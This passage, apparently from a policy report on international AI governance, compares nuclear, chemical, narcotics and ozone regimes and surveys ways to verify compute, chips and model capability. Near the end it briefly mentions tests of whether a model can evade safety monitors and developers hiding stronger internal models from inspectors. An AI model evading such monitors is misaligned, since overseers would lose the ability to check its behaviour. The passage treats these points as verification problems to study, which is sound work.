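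Korea gives this argument some support. The Council authorised a war there while the Soviet Union was absent and Communist China had no seat. Within months Chinese and American troops were fighting each other, and Soviet pilots were secretly flying for the North. The vote alone didn't cause this, since the United States was already sending forces, but it put the Council on one side of a war between great powers.

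The five permanent members have not fought a full-scale war against one another since Communist China took China's seat in 1971. Nuclear weapons probably explain this more than the veto does. In 2022 Western governments had ruled out fighting Russia before the Council voted, and they would hardly have changed their minds if Russia had been unable to veto the draft resolution. The veto also does not stop a great power from attacking a weaker country, as the invasion of Iraq showed.

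The veto has a better record of keeping the great powers in the organisation. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League, but no permanent member has left the UN. The permanent members have kept meeting in the Council through several wars in which they supported opposite sides. An AI treaty that subjected the United States and China to orders they couldn't block would probably lose at least one of them, or never get both to join.

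These arguments justify a veto over the use of force, and perhaps over sanctions that might lead to it, but they are much less convincing for investigations. The sponsoring governments feared in 1945 that an inquiry might start a chain of events ending in enforcement, but governments also act without one. In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the investigators reported. A government that suspected a rival of secretly training a superintelligence might also attack based on its own intelligence reports. If the suspicion was wrong, inspectors might be able to show that before an attack, but only if the accused country couldn't veto their visit.

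## How regulators that own nothing have performed

Any permanent member can block the Security Council, but much of the work of controlling a dangerous technology happens before a case reaches the Council. Inspectors have to find out what a country is doing, and they usually work for a body that does not run the technology itself. The American consultants of 1946 expected such a body to fail, because able people would not want the work and cheats would know more than the inspectors.

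The International Atomic Energy Agency is the longest-running test of that prediction, although it is not quite a regulator that owns nothing. Its Statute allows it to store nuclear material and acquire facilities, and makes it responsible for promoting nuclear energy as well as policing it. In practice, it has laboratories for analysing samples and a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, but it runs no power stations or enrichment plants and cannot order a halt.

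### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

A government first declares its material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. Each plant then keeps accounts. Let B be the stock at the start of a period, R what the plant receives, S what it ships out and E the stock it measures at the end. The material unaccounted for, M, is

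M = B + R − S − E

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If it measures only 109 kg, then M is 1 kg. Someone may have stolen the missing plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the weighing may be slightly off. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so 1 kg would not cause much alarm. The method works less well in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its measurements could be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen anything.

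Inspectors check the accounts against what is in the plant. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries and decides most questions by majority, and no member has a veto. When the Board finds a country in non-compliance, it must call on the country to remedy the violation and must report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

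The IAEA's Board can act without proving that a country is building a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of the standard agreement thought such proof might be impossible to get, so they let the Board act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". He thinks the evidence should still make diversion more likely than not, and that the agency must look seriously into any reasonable explanation. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because inspectors may be able to show that a cluster ran for three weeks but not what it trained.

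By 2022 the agency had reported six countries for violations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own, so the agency caught at most four.

### The programme next door in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing, so Iraq appeared to be following the rules. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors checked declared material and in practice did not look for material that a government had failed to declare.

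After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped the method as inefficient, so few experts expected anyone to revive it. In September another team seized documents on weapon design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park refusing to hand them back.

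Iraq had also planned to divert material the inspectors did know about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. It meant to extract the uranium between inspections, but the Gulf War stopped the programme.

The IAEA responded by expanding its inspections and the information it collected. In the early 1990s its Board reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites and asked countries to submit designs for new plants as soon as they decided to build them. The agency began to use satellite images, intelligence from governments, and swabs that can pick up microscopic particles of uranium. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must declare related research, uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and must let inspectors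 visit more places, generally at 24 hours' notice.

The stronger rules still leave large gaps. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, the IAEA counted 137 that also had the Additional Protocol. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. Among the 45 states without the protocol, it could draw that limited conclusion for only 31, according to a table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. It drew no conclusion for the other 14 because they still had an outdated version of a simplified agreement.

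Thirty years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the agency could give full assurance about fewer than half of the countries it safeguarded. Most of the others have little nuclear material, and these figures do not mean that dozens of them are hiding weapons programmes.

### North Korea: caught early, armed anyway

The new methods worked in North Korea almost at once. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the plant and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste.

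North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

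That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It claimed that only one day of the notice period was left because it had served the rest in 1993. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme in 2006, the year North Korea tested a bomb.

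Despite having no nuclear industry of its own, the IAEA detected North Korea's violation thirteen years before the nuclear test. The governments that received its findings could not agree on a response that would change North Korea's mind. The freeze gained about eight years, which would be a long time in AI development, and it came from a bilateral bargain that offered the country something it wanted.

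### Iran, from inspection to war

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and IAEA reports showed that Iran kept complying at first but complied less as American pressure grew.

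Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told its Board in 2025 that the agency had also found man-made uranium particles on visits in 2019 and 2020 at three places Iran had never declared. He had spent years asking Iran to explain the particles. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline.

On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has still not seen the plant. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

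Before the attack, the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That is a short technical step from the 90% or so that weapons usually need, and Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). Nobody outside Iran has been able to check where the stock is since the attack.

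Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law. That autumn it let inspectors back into many of the undamaged sites, as Grossi told the Board in November (IAEA (2025)). War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. After Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)), but fighting resumed within weeks.

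On 9 September the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the report, and in the Council either of them can veto action. In 2006, after an earlier Board report, the Council demanded that Iran stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time because both countries oppose it.

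Access had barely improved by the end of November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that he saw no evidence of Iran repairing the bombed sites (Free Press Journal (2026), *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks (Rahman (2026), *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

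Before the September vote, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that no country could open bombed plants to inspectors while the bombing might start again, and that the agency had stopped inspections first by pulling its people out. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning.

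The danger was real during the fighting, but it doesn't explain why Iran has not given the agency even a written account of its uranium. Iran may be withholding one because a list of locations would help its enemies target them, a reason it can't easily admit. The Board did not need evidence of diversion, because it can find a country in non-compliance for refusing to cooperate.

The case raises a problem for any AI treaty that relies on force. In early June 2025 inspectors could report Iran's stock of enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to say how much uranium it had. MIRI's draft would let states bomb a data centre that breaks the rules, but a government that expects this has a reason not to declare its data centres. After an attack, it may also refuse to say where the surviving chips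 and copies of the weights are. The attackers would then know less about the programme, and its owners would have a stronger motive to continue it.

### The countries that inspectors hardly visit

All these cases concern countries that had promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council, which made no such promise, have voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect civilian plants they offer. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at just ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to JAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspection only at particular sites, while North Korea accepts no inspection at all.

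The International Atomic Energy Agency has never limited the arsenal of a country that already had one. The United States and Russia limited theirs through bilateral treaties with their own inspectors, until Russia stopped the visits in 2022. This matters for AI because the rules would have to restrain the countries that are ahead. If an AI treaty exempted the United States and China from mandatory inspections, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, inspectors would spend their time in countries with little frontier AI to inspect.

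Still, the agency's safeguards may have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries at nine. Many governments gave up the option of building nuclear weapons partly because inspections gave them some confidence that their neighbours had done the same. Alliances and American pressure also mattered.

### UN inspectors in Iraq, and who else was listening

In April 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. An embargo on Iraqi oil was to stay in place until the inspectors were satisfied.

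UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme by tracing imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of it, far more than its hospitals could have used. After inspectors kept asking where the rest had gone, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It admitted much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

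UNSCOM didn't need to own weapons to do this work, but it did need intelligence, which it had to get from governments. The United States lent it U-2 spy planes, governments lent it staff, and several supplied equipment for listening to the Iraqi units that hid documents and parts. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, usually to excuse its obstruction, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

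By then the inspectors had left. They withdrew in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. A year later the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than on loan from governments. Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors for almost four years after the withdrawal.

UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq at the end of November 2002 and had found no evidence of revived weapons programmes by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. American teams then searched the country and found no stockpiles, only old munitions from before 1991. UNSCOM's work had therefore been more thorough than most governments believed. An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation as UNSCOM, because the government with the best intelligence about secret data centres would also gain most from seeing inside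 its rivals' laboratories.

### Chemical weapons: a power nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has the same rules for every member, including the great powers. The OPCW, which enforces it, watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. This is the best example of a body that owns nothing overseeing great powers as they give up weapons. But the two countries were not giving up much, because by the 1990s both armies saw chemical weapons as dangerous to store and of little use against a nuclear-armed enemy.

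The treaty also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and that country can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it, so a few allies of the accused country can't block it. MIRI's draft instead requires its council to approve each inspection, which lets the United States or China block one.

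Yet no member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A country that asks risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it might face an inspection request in return. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia said it had destroyed its stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type that Soviet scientists had developed. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection, since a few grams of poison would have been almost impossible to find. An AI treaty would work better if the inspectorate chose some sites at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

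Syria shows the limits of relying on states' own declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American attack and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. After its government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 suspect sites, compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

Even so, having inspections is much better than having none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons for years after signing it. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than anything in the treaty, exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and AI companies could make the same objection.

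### Capping morphine and phasing out CFCs

Two other sets of rules limited how much of a product companies could make. The first dates from the League of Nations and covered narcotic drugs. Under a 1925 convention, a Permanent Central Opium Board collected figures on their production and trade. A 1931 convention then required each government to estimate how much its doctors and scientists would need the next year. A small Supervisory Body checked the estimates and wrote its own for countries that sent none, including those that had not joined the convention. The total limited what the world's factories could legally make. If a country imported more than its estimate allowed, exporting countries had to stop selling to it for the rest of the year.

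The scheme worked well on legal manufacturers, which were few and operated in countries with functioning tax and customs records. Legal production fell towards the amount needed for medicine. Illegal manufacture moved to places with weaker enforcement, first Turkey and Bulgaria and then increasingly Japanese-controlled parts of China. The International Narcotics Control Board runs a similar system of estimates today, while an enormous illegal trade continues.

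An AI regulator could try to cap computing in the same way, but deciding on the total would be harder. A hospital needs only so much morphine, whereas there is no obvious limit to how much computing a business could use.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It has a secretariat but no inspectors. Members report their own production and imports, and a committee follows up when the figures show a problem. The treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Once most large economies had joined, a country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and customers for those chemicals.

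The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and richer countries helped them buy new equipment through a special fund. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The world has now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Because the measurements were made outside China, the government could not withhold or veto them. A data centre releases no comparable substance into the air, although a very large one draws power and gives off heat that outsiders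 can measure.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, is an international body with legal power over frontier AI companies it doesn't own. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order changes. If the risk is serious enough, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

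The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission doesn't need American consent, because its power comes from controlling access to a market of about 450 million people.

The same fact limits what the Commission can do. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't stop anyone from training it in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The Act also exempts military and national security uses and most research before a model goes on sale, so the Commission might have little power over a company that built a superintelligence for its own use. Other international bodies can't easily copy the EU's system because it relies on common courts and laws that apply directly to companies, which its 27 member countries have spent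 decades building. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Famous cases can mislead, so it helps to look at more treaties. In a 2022 study that Trager and colleagues cite for their trade-based scheme, Steven Hoffman and his colleagues gathered 224 studies that had tried to measure the effects of international treaties, on subjects from human rights and the environment to security and trade. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

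Trade and finance treaties consistently worked as intended, but most others did not. Among the features negotiators could choose for those other treaties, only an enforcement mechanism seemed likely to improve results. This supports using trade penalties to enforce AI rules, and it counts against an agreement that requires reporting but has no means of enforcement.

Countries choose which treaties to join, which weakens the evidence in a way that better statistics can only partly correct. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries join a treaty against some practice, and 57 of those 60 avoid the practice, compared with 20 of the 40 that stay out. The treaty seems to raise good behaviour from 50% to 95%. But if those 57 countries joined because they had no interest in the practice, the treaty has changed nothing. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that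 high compliance often means a treaty required little.

The same problem affects the finding about enforcement. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to obey, so a treaty with penalties might look effective because it was easy to obey. Selection can also make treaties look useless even when they slow the damage, if countries mainly write them about problems that are getting worse. A treaty that changes the behaviour of countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol did, will also seem weaker than it is when members are compared with non-members.

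The cases described here are also a selective sample, because they leave out bodies that governments never managed to create, such as the Atomic Development Authority. How successful the cases seem also depends on when they are judged, since a list of the IAEA's successes written in 1989 would have included Iraq.

### What the successes had in common

Four conditions seem to have made a technology easier to limit from outside: users had a substitute, few companies or countries produced it, inspectors could see what went into it, and countries gained something by joining.

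| Case | Substitutes | Few producers | Visible inputs | Benefits for joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trade and money | Almost complete phase-out |
| Declared chemical weapons | Yes, other weapons | No, many factories could make them | Partly | Trade in chemicals, technical help | Declared stocks destroyed; some secret use |
| Legal narcotics | Partly | Yes | Partly | Secure medical supply | Legal output capped; illegal trade grew |
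| Nuclear safeguards | Partly, through alliances | Yes | Mostly | Reactors, fuel and technical help | Few new nuclear powers; existing ones exempt |
| Weapons in Iraq after 1991 | No | Yes, one country | Partly | End of the oil embargo | Weapons destroyed; access lost |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Yes | Yes, for now | Possible, through chips | Untested |

With so few cases, the table can't show how much each condition matters. But the Montreal Protocol had all four and did best. Substitutes were especially important, because companies such as DuPont could sell them and stopped fighting the rules.

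Frontier AI has few producers, and Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. The inputs to frontier AI are also visible, as long as progress depends on huge data centres. Better algorithms could weaken both advantages.

Existing and specialised models can do much of what people want from AI. But a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals has no substitute for more powerful AI, just as North Korea had no substitute for nuclear weapons.

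Negotiators can do more about the benefits of joining than about the other conditions. Belfield proposes that his certifying agency both check compliance and spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Together with access to advanced chips, that would be a good offer to Brazil or Indonesia. It would mean much less to the United States, which designs the chips, or to China if it had learned to make its own. Neither country needs a treaty to get AI, but a treaty could restrain each one's rival. They would value that only if they feared the race more than they hoped to win it.

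## Can outsiders check what AI developers are doing?

Outsiders can already count AI chips and walk through data centres, if the owners let them in. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder, especially when the owner wants to keep secrets from the inspectors. A stop-only regulator would need to do both, because a limit on training has little effect if nobody can tell when a developer exceeds it.

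In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways the United States and China could each check that the other was complying with an agreement. They assumed that a country that cheated would use a government's money and expertise. They think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, although most of the methods they describe need years of research. Until then, governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

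| What outsiders observe | What it can show | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips a country or company could have | Possible now for new chips; older ones are harder to trace | Low for users, higher for chipmakers |
| Power use and satellite images | Where the largest data centres are | Possible now | Low |
| Visits to data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Possible now, but needs many inspectors | High |
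| Records of computing jobs | Whether a large training run could have taken place | Needs research if the owner may be lying | High, unless new hardware hides the details |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Possible now, but unreliable | High |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and undeclared work | Possible now | High for staff |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few companies that make them rather than search for hidden data centres, which are hard to find unless they are enormous. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even without cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone with access to power records. A thousand need only 0.7 megawatts, about what an ordinary factory might use.

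Inspectors who know where the chips should be can count them, install cameras, and return to check whether any have been removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as ready to use, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and co-authors, who think the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. That audit adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and a constant watch for deception.

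Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km from the server. Inspectors wouldn't have to enter the building and might learn only roughly where the chip was. But Scher and Thiergart think chips would first need better protection against tampering.

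Governments could try some of these checks before a treaty depends on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares checks on chips that American companies sell abroad. Video inspections are fairly well established and intrusive mainly during setup. A newer idea is to ask a buyer at short notice to return particular chips, which shows that the buyer still has them. Officials could also ask whether a buyer's declared use of the chips fits its line of business, which is hardly intrusive.

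Chip tracking usually leaves out ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break the rules. That question will matter more as training gets more efficient.

### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the time a developer needs to reach a compute threshold:

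time = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Earlier examples assumed 50%, but 40% is also realistic. With 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the times for other cases.

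| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

MIRI's draft would allow 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. These chips would reach the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval in 18 days, its 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models in about six months, and its ban at 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Inspectors could therefore safely ignore them for a while when enforcing the ban, but would have to trust that some smaller runs followed the rules.

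A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so monthly inspections of a large data centre would be useless without a record of what the chips did between visits.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. The 16 unmonitored chips could train a model as capable as one of today's 10^24 FLOP models in six months instead of five years, and the large cluster could train one as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model in three days. To keep the same five-year margin, a regulator would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10^23 FLOP and cut the number of chips allowed to go unmonitored from 16 to one.

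### What the chips are doing

A data centre could keep a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors would check the register and see whether enough chip-hours were unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. At the speeds in the table, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

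Outsiders could check the declared computing jobs by rerunning some of them and comparing the results. This would require a computer that both governments trust not to leak the contents, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange. Measuring the chips' power use would reveal less, but it probably can't distinguish training from other work if the owner is trying to disguise it.

Slowing down the connections between chips may be more practical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering a customer only requires sending a short stream of text. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones out of each group. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and a single group would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and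 Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to visit the building but wouldn't have to see any code.

Research is harder to monitor than computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check training on monitored clusters for new methods. They could also review the training data and, if a treaty limited the use of AI-written text in it, use software to detect such text. These reviews might expose a secret discovery if someone used it on a monitored cluster, but they would miss work done entirely on undeclared chips.

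### Testing models and talking to staff

Tests of finished models come closest to measuring the dangers people fear, but an inspector has to be sure of testing the right model, because a company might submit a less capable version than the one it uses internally. The tests are also unreliable, as Scholefield and colleagues admit, although the treaty they propose depends on them.

Staff can report things that no instrument would pick up, such as an undeclared site or a plan to break the rules next year. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology, to work well for many kinds of rule. But an engineer whose family lives under the government she accuses takes a much bigger risk than one who can call a lawyer and a newspaper, so these methods would probably work better in some countries than in others.

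Some developers have begun to invite outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let evaluators from several organisations check such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The figures on computing power would be especially useful to a regulator because they could show a shift of chips from serving customers to training models.

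### Why compute thresholds age

A threshold fixed in FLOP gets looser every year as better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses trends in capability and training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in models comes from larger training runs and how much from better software.

Outsiders can also badly misjudge how much compute developers use. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was far less than outsiders had estimated. Anyone who infers what a company is doing from the size of its data centres could make the same mistake.

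*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the advances helps anyone with unmonitored chips.

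Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's figure covers only most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more. He guesses that even with the latest methods, matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft. A thousand hidden chips would need eight years to do that much computation, but ten thousand would need less than ten months. The disclosure therefore shortens the time a halt would hold, but doesn't make a halt unverifiable.

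### Models that anyone can download

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Developers also have stronger models that they use only internally, so the gap to the real frontier is probably larger.

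If these lags persist, a regulator that stops a closed model after a worrying test may have only a few months before people can download something similar. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring its use there, but that doesn't work for weights that thousands of people already have. An agreement would have to cover developers of downloadable models before they release the weights.

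### Measuring capability instead

Some developers would rather limit something closer to capability itself than limit compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed a shared measure of how well models predict text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is −log p, and the average over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Better predictions give a lower loss.

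Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, but he doesn't say where the first limit should be.

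This measure has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. A regulator could also track the loss during training and stop the run as it neared the limit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

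Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made a similar objection for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He argued that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In his main example, which Faisal repeats, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

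*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that developers would also adapt to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and by using the delay to find better ways to train.

Comparing companies is even harder. As Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens, its model's average loss per token is 0.8. If the other divides it into 200, its model's average is 0.6, and the model appears to be far past Pachocki's danger zone. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model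 on the same secret text, but the measure would still omit reinforcement learning.

Kaplan supports publishing losses, but would combine several other measures: a capability score after all training ends, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors working inside the companies check the results. These measures describe the danger better than loss does, but the capability score and the tests may come only after a dangerous model exists.

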